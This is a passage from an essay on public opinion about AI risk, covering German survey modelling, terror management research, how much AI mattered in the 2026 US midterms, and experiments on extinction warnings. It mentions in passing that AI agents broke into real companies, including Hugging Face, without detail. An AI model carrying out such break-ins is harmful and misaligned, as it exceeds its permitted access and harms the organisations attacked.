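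Politics matters less consistently. In *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, conservatives saw more risk than others in driverless cars and in AI that diagnoses illness. For AI in general, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### Trust, stories and other people

Most people can't inspect an AI model, so they have to judge the people in charge of it. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) reviews earlier research, which found that people who trust government, science and the media are more willing to accept AI in public life. Studies from southern Europe and Latin America found that fears about jobs were especially strong where people had little trust in institutions. This makes sense, since workers who expect the government to retrain them have less to fear from automation. People may also lose trust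 in a government because it promotes a technology they dislike.

People with little experience of AI get ideas about it from news and fiction. Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars about the dominant stories for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*. The scholars complained that cheerful stories are too optimistic or treat AI as magic, while gloomy ones are about machines taking over or threatening someone's livelihood. They thought this polarisation was unhelpful and wanted more stories about everyday uses. Their complaint may be fair, but the interviews took place in 2020, before most people had used a chatbot, and the study recorded what experts believe about audiences without measuring how the stories affected anyone.

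In the June 2023 German survey that Cremaschi and colleagues analysed, 92 percent of people who had recently seen or heard something about AI in the media wanted legal requirements for it, compared with 82 percent of those who had not. Yet media exposure had almost no connection with the fear that AI would become uncontrollable, even though the survey took place about four weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction made headlines around the world. The coverage may have made AI look like something governments deal with, while doing little to change how dangerous it seemed. Or people who follow the news may be more inclined to want laws.

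Many people get the news from someone they know. Sociologists who studied American elections in the 1940s found that conversation with respected members of a community influenced voters more than the mass media did directly. They called this the two-step flow of influence, in which opinion leaders follow the media closely, then pass on what they learn along with their own views. For example, a union representative might hear on a podcast that AI will take the night shifts, then repeat the claim to a worker who never reads about AI but trusts him because he has defended her before. Trippenbach and colleagues cite later studies that found the same pattern in other countries, and note that many of today's opinion leaders are online.

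A campaign might therefore achieve more by reaching a few hundred trusted people than by getting a million views, but it would lose control of the message. A union representative, for example, may leave out the risk of extinction, or add that the warnings are a trick to frighten workers into accepting lower pay.

In the German survey, people who had discussed AI with friends were somewhat more likely to have heard of the European Union's planned AI law (26 percent against 18), but having these discussions was almost unrelated to support for regulation. This is a weak test of the two-step flow, because the survey didn't record what the friends had said. If half of them praised AI and half condemned it, their influence could be large and still cancel out.

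People also respond to what they think others believe, which can make a view spread very quickly. Suppose ten nurses at a staff meeting all dislike the new software. The boldest will object regardless of what the others do. Another will object once she has heard one objection, another once she has heard two, and so on up to the most timid, who needs to hear nine. All ten will object within a few minutes. But if the nurse who needed one objection needs two instead, only the boldest will object. A manager counting objections would then find one critic instead of ten, although all ten nurses still dislike the software.

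The Center for AI Safety relied on this mechanism when it published its list of worried experts. It could also work on the public, or in reverse if people came to think that everyone else found the subject silly. But the national polls asked Americans only for their own views on AI. To find out whether many people are keeping quiet, a pollster would also have to ask what they think their neighbours believe, and compare the two.

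### A German map of opinions

The influences described so far affect one another. For example, education may affect interest in AI, which affects what people read and, in turn, what they want from the law. Cremaschi and colleagues tried to map these effects together, using telephone interviews with 1,506 people aged 14 and over. The polling company FORSA had carried out the interviews for the German government on 26–28 June 2023.

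Their map is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each survey question is a point and arrows connect questions whose answers help to predict one another. The questions with arrows leading into a given question are its parents. The network treats the probability of any complete set of answers as a product, with one term for each question:

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = P(X₁ | parents of X₁) × … × P(Xₙ | parents of Xₙ)

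Each term is the probability of one answer, given the answers to that question's parents. A missing arrow between two questions means that, once we know the answers to certain other questions, the answer to one doesn't help us predict the answer to the other. The network for the German data has an arrow between interest in AI and having heard of the EU's law. It would not need this arrow if interested people had heard of the law only because they searched for information online, so searching was not the whole explanation.

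A computer tried many arrangements of arrows and scored each on how well it fitted the answers, minus a penalty for complexity. The researchers repeated this on 2,000 resampled versions of the data and built the final network from the arrows that kept appearing. They could then enter one answer and see how the probabilities of the others changed.

Views differed most by how useful people expected AI to be and how interested they were in it. Among people who strongly agreed that AI would make everyday life easier, 68 percent saw its development as an opportunity and 15 percent as a risk. Among those who strongly disagreed, 66 percent saw a risk. Among people with no interest in AI, 66 percent saw a risk, compared with 25 percent of the very interested. Gender was the second-best predictor in the British survey but predicted almost nothing in Germany. The two surveys asked different questions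 and used different methods, so this may not be a real difference between the countries.

Support for legal requirements was about 90 percent overall, and the differences between groups were small by comparison. Support was 93 percent among people who thought the EU's planned rules were too weak, and still 73 percent among those who thought them too strict. Left-leaning voters were slightly more supportive than right-leaning ones, at 94 percent compared with 88 percent.

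The paper overstates these influences. It reports that opinions of the EU rules explain 32.9 percent of the variance in support for regulation, where 100 percent would mean that we could predict people's support perfectly from their opinion of the rules. The paper defines this share as Var(E(Y | X)) / Var(Y), which measures how much the average answer differs between groups relative to how much individual answers vary. Applying that formula to the paper's own table of probabilities gives only about 4.5 percent. The published shares for some of the outcomes also add up to well over 100 percent. Recalculating the share for media exposure shrinks it by a similar factor, from 12.3 percent to about 1.7, so the paper's ranking of influences on support for regulation is probably sound even though the percentages are wrong.

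Even a perfectly calculated network would not show that one opinion causes another, because several arrangements of its arrows can often fit the same data equally well. In the German network, an arrow runs from the fear that AI will become uncontrollable to the view that the EU's rules are too weak. Someone who believes that trust in institutions shapes people's fears would reverse that arrow, and the reversed version may fit just as well, so a single survey can't show which direction is right.

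The researchers also fixed some of the directions in advance, allowing no arrow from an opinion about AI to age, education, voting intention, or how much a person had read or talked about AI. This is reasonable for age but more doubtful for reading and talking, because a person who fears AI may look for more news about it. Some causes may also be missing. A general dislike of change, which the survey did not measure, could make people both uninterested in AI and afraid of it.

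Cremaschi and colleagues acknowledge that interviews conducted at a single point in time limit what they can conclude about causes, and that results from Germany may not apply elsewhere. They still recommend that campaigns stress practical benefits to people who are disengaged from AI. That advice assumes that the links they found are causal. If people find AI useless because they fear it, hearing about its benefits may not reassure them.

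### Why extinction may be hard to talk about

Campaigners have often wondered why people who accept that AI could be catastrophic do so little about it. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute this to the subject of extinction itself, arguing that people avoid thoughts of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers outside their own experience. They are advocates as well as researchers, and they want campaigns to talk about jobs and children instead. Their own test of messages supports that preference. Their psychological argument is separate from the test, and its three parts are not equally strong.

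The argument about death relies on terror management theory, a social psychology theory from the 1980s. It holds that awareness of death would terrify people if they had no defence against it. *Death anxiety in the time of COVID-19* explains the theory's two kinds of defence. When people are consciously thinking about death, they push the thought away, for example by turning off the news or telling themselves that they are not in a high-risk group. Once the thought is just outside their conscious mind, they defend their culture and self-esteem, because belonging to something lasting gives them a kind of immortality.

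In the usual experiment, researchers ask some people to write about their own death and others about something unpleasant but harmless, such as dental pain. After a few minutes of distraction, everyone rates an essay that criticises their country. The theory predicts that the people who wrote about death will dislike the essay more. Hundreds of published studies seemed to confirm predictions of this kind, and *Managing the terror of publication bias* (Chen et al., 2025) reviewed at least 643 of them.

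Larger and more careful studies have mostly failed to find the effect. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2019), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated a classic experiment with 2,220 people in 21 laboratories and could not reproduce the effect under any conditions, with or without the original researchers' help in designing the test. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* describes two more failed attempts, with 101 Norwegians and 784 Americans. Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, report another five failures. In one of their studies, some participants wrote about all human life suddenly ending, which is unusually close to the message of the AI campaigns. Their later answers did not differ from those of people who wrote about dental pain, but only 47 people wrote about the end of the world, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

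Publication bias probably explains much of the earlier success. Journals prefer positive results, so failed experiments often go unpublished. *Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?* (Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues, 2022) combined 64 results from studies that reminded people of both death and a social norm. The average effect was about a third of a standard deviation, which is respectable in psychology. Different corrections for bias gave estimates ranging from a small effect in the predicted direction to one about as large as the original in the opposite direction.

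Some critics think the theory should be abandoned, as the title of Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) suggests. Treger and colleagues are more cautious despite their own failed replications. They think the theory has too much supporting evidence to dismiss, and suggest that online samples or changes in society could explain their results. That is possible, but even a large number of published successes is weak evidence if failed studies went unpublished.

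A weaker claim, that writing about death puts death in people's minds, has held up better. In *Registered Replication Report*, Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025) had students at 22 laboratories complete word fragments such as "COFF_ _", which could become "coffin" or "coffee". Students who had written about their own death produced an average of 0.17 more death-related words than the others, or about one extra word for every six students. The effect was strongest straight after the writing, which counts against the idea that people suppress thoughts of death at first and feel their influence later.

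The students had to write about death, while someone at home can close the browser, so this doesn't prove that people are happy to read about extinction. People avoid painful conversations about dying, and some presumably avoid this subject too, but a campaigner doesn't need terror management theory to predict that. The theory also doesn't clearly predict indifference to AI. According to the theory, reminders of death make people cling to their existing views, so a warning about extinction should make a person who distrusts technology companies trust them even less.

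The claim about exponential growth has a simpler basis. People tend to extend an exponential curve by adding the same amount each time instead of multiplying. If some measure of AI's ability starts at 1 and doubles every four months, it reaches 8 after a year. Someone who expects it to keep rising by 7 a year will predict 22 after three years, but it will reach 512. Trippenbach and colleagues cite experiments going back to 1975 that found this bias, and say it affects even educated people who know about it.

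The bias could make a forecast of superintelligence within a few years sound absurd to someone who would accept each step of the calculation. But rejecting the forecast for this reason is a mistake only if the growth continues, and a person who expects AI progress to level off may be making a reasonable guess. Most Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, so they don't seem to think it is moving slowly, but people can be alarmed by a technology's speed without being able to calculate it.

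The third part of the argument concerns the self-reference effect, which is people's tendency to remember information better when they have related it to themselves. For example, people are more likely to recall the word "stubborn" if they have considered whether it describes them than if they have only considered how it is spelled. Trippenbach and colleagues extend this finding from memory to engagement, and argue that people can't connect with a disaster nobody has ever experienced. The extension is plausible, though remembering a warning is different from believing it or acting on it. Extinction also does concern readers and their children personally, so the problem may instead be that they have nothing concrete to picture.

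The 1983 film *The Day After* is an awkward case for Trippenbach and colleagues' argument, because it affected public opinion and policy even though its subject was mass death in a nuclear war. They reply in a footnote that nuclear war was not abstract to that audience, because everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and many people remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War. This reply defends their point about experience well but weakens their point about death, because the film should have failed if reminders of mortality make people reject a message.

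### What real incidents bring to mind

Experience can also come from the news. In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. This often works well, because common things are usually easier to remember. It goes wrong when something is memorable for another reason, such as being horrible or recent. After a plane crash, for example, flying feels more dangerous for a while, although one crash hardly changes the odds.

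Trippenbach and colleagues give the example of Adam Raine, whose suicide made the news because of his conversations with a chatbot. They report that online searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the pause letter, the statement on extinction and the first international AI summit, then rose when stories about AI and suicide spread in late August 2025. The case was easy for any parent to imagine. They acknowledge that it may also have led people to overestimate how common such deaths are. However, searches measure curiosity, and people may have searched because politicians were already responding to the story.

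If people use the heuristic to judge AI risks, real incidents should raise their estimates of how likely similar incidents are, with much less effect on their estimates for very different dangers. For example, a break-in by AI agents should make further break-ins seem likely but do little to convince people that AI will end humanity, because there can be no past examples of that. The effect should also fade unless new cases keep appearing.

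The polls from the autumn of 2026 fit this reasonably well. In ABC's poll, more than twice as many people saw a high risk of hacking as saw a high risk of extinction, and general opinions of AI had barely moved over the summer. But a careful person who never relied on the heuristic might have given the same answers, since AI agents had already broken into a company while extinction was still hypothetical. ABC also took its poll after the incidents, so its figures can't show whether fear of hacking had risen.

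A survey experiment would be a better test. Researchers could remind half of the respondents about the break-in at Hugging Face before asking everyone how likely various dangers are. If all the respondents had already heard of the break-in, the reminder would give no new information, so any higher estimates in the reminded group would come from how easily the example came to mind.

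## How much AI matters to voters compared with other issues

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, but this puts little pressure on elected officials while voters care more about other issues. In the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, local voters sided against data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, in 40 of 41 ballot contests. But AI came last when Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, asked what had driven people's votes. Mills (2026) describes both results in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.

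### Why officials respond to what voters rank highly

Suppose a state legislator represents 100,000 voters, of whom 70,000 like a proposed rule for AI companies and 20,000 dislike it. If backing the rule would win her the votes of 1 percent of its supporters and lose her the votes of 5 percent of its opponents, she would gain 700 votes and lose 1,000. She does better by siding with the minority, even though supporters outnumber opponents by more than three to one. This happens often, because people who would lose money under a rule usually care about it more than the people it would protect.

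Lawmakers also have limited attention. A legislature can pass only so many laws in a year, and its leaders tend to choose subjects they expect voters to ask them about.

Political scientists test these ideas by comparing what the public wanted on many issues with what governments later did. The sociologist Paul Burstein reviewed such studies in 2003 and concluded that public opinion often affects policy, and more so when the issue is salient. Trippenbach and colleagues cite his review in their case for mobilising the public over AI. They also cite the political scientist Jason Barabas for the claim that elites and institutions mostly decide policy on low-salience issues.

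The evidence that public opinion and policy are correlated is fairly strong. The evidence that salience makes officials responsive is weaker, because researchers can't randomly make an issue important to a whole country. A war can alarm both the public and the government, and each might have responded without the other. Politicians also persuade voters, so they can look responsive to opinions they created. Pollsters rarely ask about obscure issues, so these studies have few to compare with the salient ones.

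Campaigners can also win without the public's attention. Trippenbach and colleagues mention a count of nearly 300 interest groups credited with particular policy changes in the United States since 1945. The count leaves out the groups that failed, so it is weak evidence of a new group's chances. Companies that want less regulation can work the same way, usually with more money.

### Open questions and questions that name AI

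Gallup regularly asks Americans an open-ended question, which Gallup (2026) worded in July as "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In February, 29 percent named the government or political leadership, 20 percent immigration, 11 percent the economy in general and 8 percent inflation or high prices (*Government, immigration top Americans' concerns*, 2026). AI was not among these leading answers.

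The economy is the most common concern elsewhere too. In 2025, Gallup asked a similar question of about 1,000 people in each of 107 countries. Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026) reports that a median of 23 percent named the economy, more than double the share for work, politics or safety.

An open-ended question shows what people already have on their minds, but AI might score close to zero even if everyone in the country thought it was the second most important problem. Pollsters also have to sort the answers into categories, and a man who says "jobs" because he expects a chatbot to take his will probably count as worried about the economy. The answers change with the news as well. Immigration stood at 19 percent in December, 10 percent in January and 20 percent in February, so a single month's ranking is a poor guide to what people will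 care about on election day.

Questions that name AI can overstate its importance to voters, because they remind people of the subject. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of midterm voters. In the same exit poll, roughly nine in ten called government corruption a major factor, and about as many said so of the cost of living. Voters could name several major factors, so the result doesn't show that data centres decided their vote.

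Navigator, a progressive polling group, asked 3,000 midterm voters to choose the five issues that mattered most to their vote. *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports that 60 percent chose inflation and the cost of living and 39 percent chose jobs and the economy. Healthcare, Social Security and Medicare, corruption, and immigration each got between 30 and 34 percent. AI was not among these six issues. But when the same survey made voters choose between two positions on AI, those who wanted more regulation led by 48 points (Navigator Research, *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave*, 2026). The exact margin may be unreliable, because Navigator also describes a smaller lead, 36 points on healthcare, as the strongest it found.

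| Poll of midterm voters | What people had to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, reported by Mills | Say what drove their vote | AI 1%, the lowest option |
| Navigator, reported by Xu and colleagues | Choose their top five issues | Cost of living 60%; AI not among the six leading issues |
| CBS News exit poll | Say whether AI data centres were a factor | A major factor for more than half |
| Navigator Research | Choose between two positions on AI | More regulation ahead by 48 points |

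All four results could come from the same voters. The first two are more useful to a politician because they measure AI against other issues.

Trippenbach and colleagues report that people in the Seismic Foundation's five-country survey of June 2025 ranked the use of AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment, so its low ranking is not unique to America. The comparison somewhat understates concern about AI, though, because people fear that AI will cause unemployment and poor mental health.

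A survey experiment could measure the salience of AI without asking people to rank issues. Researchers could show people pairs of imaginary candidates whose party, healthcare policy and AI policy vary at random, then ask which one they would vote for. If changing the AI policy hardly affected their choices, AI's salience would be low, even if they said it was important.

### Why some people put other dangers first

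In 2023, Rethink Priorities found that 59 percent of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction and 26 percent disagreed. *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports another Rethink Priorities survey, in which a new sample responded to the same statement and explained their answers. In this sample, 31.2 percent disagreed, and the researchers sorted these people's comments by theme.

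The most common objection, raised by 36 percent of objectors (about 11 percent of the whole sample), was that other priorities were more important. Younger objectors said this more often than older ones (43.3 percent compared with 27.8 percent), and many people mentioned climate change. Among all objectors, 23.4 percent didn't believe that AI would cause extinction, 21.6 percent thought it was not a threat yet, and only 2.9 percent dismissed the danger as science fiction.

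Many of the objectors rejected the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. One respondent wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad." The researchers point out that a person could believe that and still want strict rules for AI companies. The comparison conveyed the scale of the danger in few words, but it may have somewhat reduced public support for the statement.

This study doesn't show how highly the people who agreed ranked AI, because the researchers didn't formally analyse their comments. The "not yet" objection is weaker than it was in 2023, now that AI agents have broken into real companies. But someone who meant only that extinction was not imminent could still raise that objection.

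### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress, and some of their winners had campaigned on AI or data centres. *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn't stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler) lists Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who was elected governor of Texas. Both drew on voters' unease about data centres. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also says opposition to data centres helped shape key races.

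Many of these candidates might have won anyway. President Trump's approval was 38 percent in early exit polls, and about three-quarters of voters were dissatisfied or angry about the country's direction. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in *AISN #85*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, that it was unclear how strongly AI had affected the congressional results, even though the Center had reason to claim a victory.

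Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* offers some evidence for that claim from an August survey of 1,000 adults. Among people who opposed data centres in their community, 48 percent planned to vote for the Democrat in their House race and 25 percent for the Republican. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. But it is a correlation, and some people may have turned against data centres because Trump had praised them.

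Most Republican voters in the CBS exit poll opposed a new data centre in their area, but that opposition did not decide their vote, and they overwhelmingly chose Republican candidates.

A ballot measure removes this conflict, because a Republican can vote against a data centre without voting for a Democrat. That helps to explain the 40 victories. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down a proposal for extra review of large developments. *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that they ranged from outright bans to zoning rules. The results show strong feeling in places where somebody had put the question on the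 ballot, but they are weaker evidence of opinion in the rest of the country.

Most opposition to data centres also has little to do with the behaviour of AI. When the August survey asked opponents why they objected, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life and 10 percent utility bills. Many of these people would presumably also oppose a noisy factory that used as much water. Another 13 percent distrusted AI or the AI industry, and one of them wanted AI "proven safe before any massive full scale deployment", which is close to what the campaigns want. Brent Buchanan, Cygnal's founder, heard people in focus groups call data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* describes data centres as a convenient proxy for larger debates about the future.

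Concern about AI's effect on jobs is harder to separate from concern about the economy in general. In March, an analyst quoted in GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* predicted that AI would be "background music" in the election, making people more anxious about the economy without becoming the main subject. The Navigator survey is consistent with this. Jobs and the economy were a top-five issue for 47 percent of younger voters and 27 percent of those over 65. This could be because younger workers have more of their careers left for AI to disrupt, but they also have less savings and less secure jobs, and the question didn't mention AI. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, said that young union members in Michigan feared for the careers they were just starting. His account suggests that some voters linked AI to their worries about work, but it doesn't show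 how many did.

The evidence that people voted on the danger of losing control of AI is much weaker. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good, but that total includes people worried about their jobs, children or electricity bills. Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote major state laws on AI, both won seats in Congress, but they were Democrats in a very good year for Democrats. Ten of the 17 candidates backed by the main pro-regulation funding group won, compared with at least 41 of 48 for its main rival, which supported many candidates in safe seats. These results reflect how the groups chose candidates at least as much as what voters thought of AI.

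Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. Mamo thought they were responding to public resistance, though he said he hadn't seen their private polls. If he is right, an issue can influence a governor when it matters to voters in the places where a company wants to build, even if it ranks near the bottom of voters' concerns nationally.

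### Films and protests as precedents

Campaigners hope that a film or a protest movement could make AI matter more to voters, as they believe earlier ones did for other dangers. Trippenbach and colleagues say that films including the nuclear-war drama *The Day After* and *An Inconvenient Truth*, Al Gore's 2006 documentary about climate change, raised the salience of an issue and mobilised the public. Their list of films does not show how large the effects were or how long they lasted.

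The psychologist Jessica Nolan surveyed cinema audiences and university students to study the effects of *An Inconvenient Truth*. Watching the film increased viewers' knowledge of global warming, their concern about it and their willingness to reduce their own emissions. In the student study, however, willingness did not necessarily lead to action. The cinema audiences' reactions may also not be typical, because people who buy a ticket for a climate documentary are unusually interested in the climate. None of these results measures salience, since a viewer can become more worried about the climate and still care more about her wages.

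The House of Representatives passed a bill to cap emissions in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it, and Congress did not pass a major climate law until 2022. It is hard to give a film from 2006 much credit for that law.

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*. President Ronald Reagan saw it before the broadcast and wrote in his diary that it had left him "greatly depressed". Within days of the broadcast, the first of a new group of American nuclear missiles arrived in West Germany as planned. Reagan signed a treaty abolishing such missiles four years later, but by then the Soviet Union had a new leader who also wanted a treaty. The film may have influenced Reagan, but it also reached a public that had been marching against nuclear weapons for years, so it is a poor guide to whether a film can make people care about a danger few already think about.

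Trippenbach and colleagues also cite the political scientist Omar Wasow's work on Black protest in the 1960s, which provides stronger evidence because he compared places with more and less exposure to protests. He found that both nonviolent and violent protests drew attention, but nonviolent ones moved news coverage and white voters towards civil rights, while violent ones moved white voters towards the Republicans and their promise of law and order. A campaign that makes AI a more prominent issue could likewise help its opponents if people dislike its methods.

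### The argument that only importance is missing

In late 2026, 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, wrote that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia already agree with campaigners that AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them". It argued that politicians would act if it were, because they fear being blamed for a disaster after ignoring warnings.

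80,000 Hours argues that a determined American government could stop the race to superintelligence at home without much difficulty. Only a few thousand experts know how to pursue it, and they need very expensive machines that come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. The government could also seek a treaty with China or, if China refused, use concessions, threats and, as a last resort, sabotage. 80,000 Hours accepts that this would require AI risk to be the country's top priority, or perhaps its second or third.

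The first two premises are mostly right. The polls show wide concern, though most Americans chose "too fast", which is milder than "dangerously fast". Every ranking from 2025 and 2026 described above puts AI well below the leading issues. The target would be hard to reach, because to become even the third most common choice in Navigator's survey, AI would have to overtake healthcare, which a third of voters put in their top five.

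Becoming voters' top issue might not be enough either. Trump had promised to tame inflation, but it got worse, according to Boak, Yoo and Lodhi in *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections*. Voters punished his party for high prices but did not get lower ones. If the harm were human extinction, punishing a government afterwards would be too late to help. 80,000 Hours could fairly reply that a president has more control over a few dozen buildings than over the price of food.

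Which worry about AI becomes important to voters also matters. If they care mainly about water and electricity, officials can satisfy them with zoning rules while companies build data centres elsewhere. Google announced a $15 billion expansion of its data centres in Malaysia around the time of the midterms. 80,000 Hours seems aware of this problem, since it advises people who fear losing control of AI to say so directly when they contact a politician.

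The forecast that new incidents will suddenly make people care more about AI is plausible but unproven. Gallup's figures for immigration show that an issue can double in importance within a month. Yet the break-ins of summer 2026 barely changed Americans' general opinion of AI, and a few months later the cost of living still dominated the election. A deadlier incident might have a larger effect, though a sudden rise in concern can also fade quickly.

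The advice to contact politicians depends much less on how voters nationally rank AI. 80,000 Hours cites surveys in which more than 90 percent of congressional staff said a visit or personal email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member. Staff may overstate this, since part of their job is to make constituents feel heard. But almost nobody contacts a member's office about most issues, and many members still know little about AI. A few dozen worried constituents could plausibly change one member's vote on safety testing, even in a district where hardly anyone else would name AI as a problem.

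## What warnings of catastrophe do to people's beliefs

People have to be worried about losing control of AI before they contact a politician about it, and campaigns usually try to worry them with warnings. In experiments, people warned that AI could cause a catastrophe rate one as somewhat more likely when asked within minutes, in the same survey. The warnings don't seem to make people care much less about present harms. Researchers know very little about whether the change in beliefs lasts or leads anyone to act.

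### How to measure the effect of a warning

Suppose 1,000 people take part in a survey experiment. A computer picks 500 of them at random to read a warning about AI, and the other 500, the control group, read nothing. Before reading the warning, 40 percent of the first group say that AI concerns them. Afterwards, 52 percent do. In the control group, the share rises from 41 to 45 percent over the same period. (These numbers are invented.)

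The warning can't explain the whole 12-point rise, because concern in the control group rose by 4 points without it. Perhaps the first round of questions made people think about AI, or perhaps there was an alarming story in the news that day. Subtracting the control group's change leaves the estimated effect of the warning:

(52 − 40) − (45 − 41) = 8 percentage points

The subtraction is fair because the people who read the warning were chosen at random, so anything else that changed people's minds should have affected both groups about equally.

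Many researchers skip the first round of questions because answering them can reveal what the experiment is about. They would compare 52 percent with 45 percent and estimate an effect of 7 points. With 500 people in each group, chance could shift that estimate by about 6 points in either direction, so an experiment of this size can barely distinguish a modest effect from none.

An average can also hide opposite reactions. An effect of 8 points could mean that the warning alarmed 8 people in every 100 and left the rest as they were, or that it alarmed 15 and led 7 who had been concerned to stop worrying.

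### Headlines about extinction

Two political scientists in Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi (2025), ran the largest test of warnings about AI, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. They preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance so that they could not choose whichever results looked best afterwards.

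Each participant in the main groups saw five headlines with a few lines of text under each. One group's headlines were all about existential risk, another's were about present harms, and a third's were about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi started with real news items and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the New York Times, so that no group's headlines were better written or more partisan than another's. This design makes the groups easier to compare but is less realistic, since few people read five warnings of catastrophe in a row.

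The headlines about existential risk raised people's belief that AI could cause such a catastrophe. On a scale from 1 to 5, the rise was 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The average would rise by 0.25 if one reader in four moved up one point and nobody else changed.

The third experiment also asked the question on a scale from 1 to 10, and the rise there was 0.31 points, only about half as large in proportion to the length of the scale. The study had registered 69 hypotheses. At the usual threshold for significance, about three or four of 69 tests would succeed by luck even if the headlines had no effect, so Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of tests. After that correction, chance could easily explain the rise.

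In every group, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought the present harms were more likely. But they rated the impact of the two, if they happened, as about equal. This is probably because people give a high number to anything that sounds serious, and a ten-point scale can't show how much worse a catastrophe for humanity would be than biased decisions or misinformation.

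*Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, the University of Zurich's press release about the experiments, quotes Gilardi as saying that people are "much more worried about present risks". That is a reasonable summary of what they thought likely, but it doesn't show that they would mind a catastrophe less.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Many critics of the campaigns argue that talking about extinction distracts from the harm AI is already doing to people. *Examining popular arguments against AI existential risk*, a philosophical paper, calls this the Distraction Argument. It lists Timnit Gebru, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and Nick Clegg, a former executive at Meta, among the sceptics who have criticised the focus on existential risk.

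The argument starts from the fact that attention is limited. A senator who spends her five minutes at a hearing asking about superintelligence can't spend them asking about software that rejects job applicants because of their race. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, warned in 2023 that stressing hypothetical harms would shift money and lawmakers' attention away from existing ones. Some critics add that this would suit technology companies, which have more to lose from rules on the products they sell now than from rules on systems nobody has built.

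Hoes and Gilardi tested the part of this argument about ordinary people's opinions. If talk of extinction distracts people, those who read the headlines about existential risk should have rated present harms lower than the control group did. The table shows the differences. The last column gives roughly how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large, after correction for multiple tests.

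| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Scale | Difference from control group | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 1% |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 22% |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 56% |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 37% |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 71% |
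| Their impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 5.1% |
| Their impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 67% |

Only one of the seven differences was in the direction critics predicted. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower, narrowly missing the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance. The drop didn't reappear in the larger third experiment. A calculation from the published figures suggests that the third experiment could have missed a drop of about 0.2 points but probably not one of 0.4, so any distracting effect of the headlines was small.

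In the first experiment, the headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing present harms too, and this was the one clear result, in the opposite direction. It makes sense, because someone who has just read that AI is dangerous has little reason to conclude that it is safe in other ways. But the evidence for this effect was also weaker in the third experiment, so it may be due to chance.

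The experiments don't settle the larger argument. The headlines about extinction didn't replace any others, because the control group saw no headlines at all. Newspaper space is limited, so an article about extinction may push out one about biased software. Readers who never see the second article can't worry about what it reports, even if the first doesn't change their opinion of bias. Extinction may also compete with present harms for hearings and grants, and experiments that showed members of the public five headlines once can't measure that effect. In the press release, Hoes was careful to say only that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

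Institutions' actions in 2023 give the critics limited support. President Biden's executive order on AI came five months after the statement on extinction made headlines, and it still dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. That August, the Ford Foundation awarded the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, its largest grant to the group so far. But three of the four sessions on risk at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November covered subjects related to existential risk, and the organisers said that present harms were better handled elsewhere. These cases are only suggestive, because nobody knows what the order or the summit would have covered without the campaigns.

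Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist and prominent critic of exaggerated claims for AI, has said he was wrong to argue that warnings of catastrophe distract from AI's present harms. He considers individual opinions and the groups that lobby for policies separately, and thinks the evidence is against the argument in both cases.

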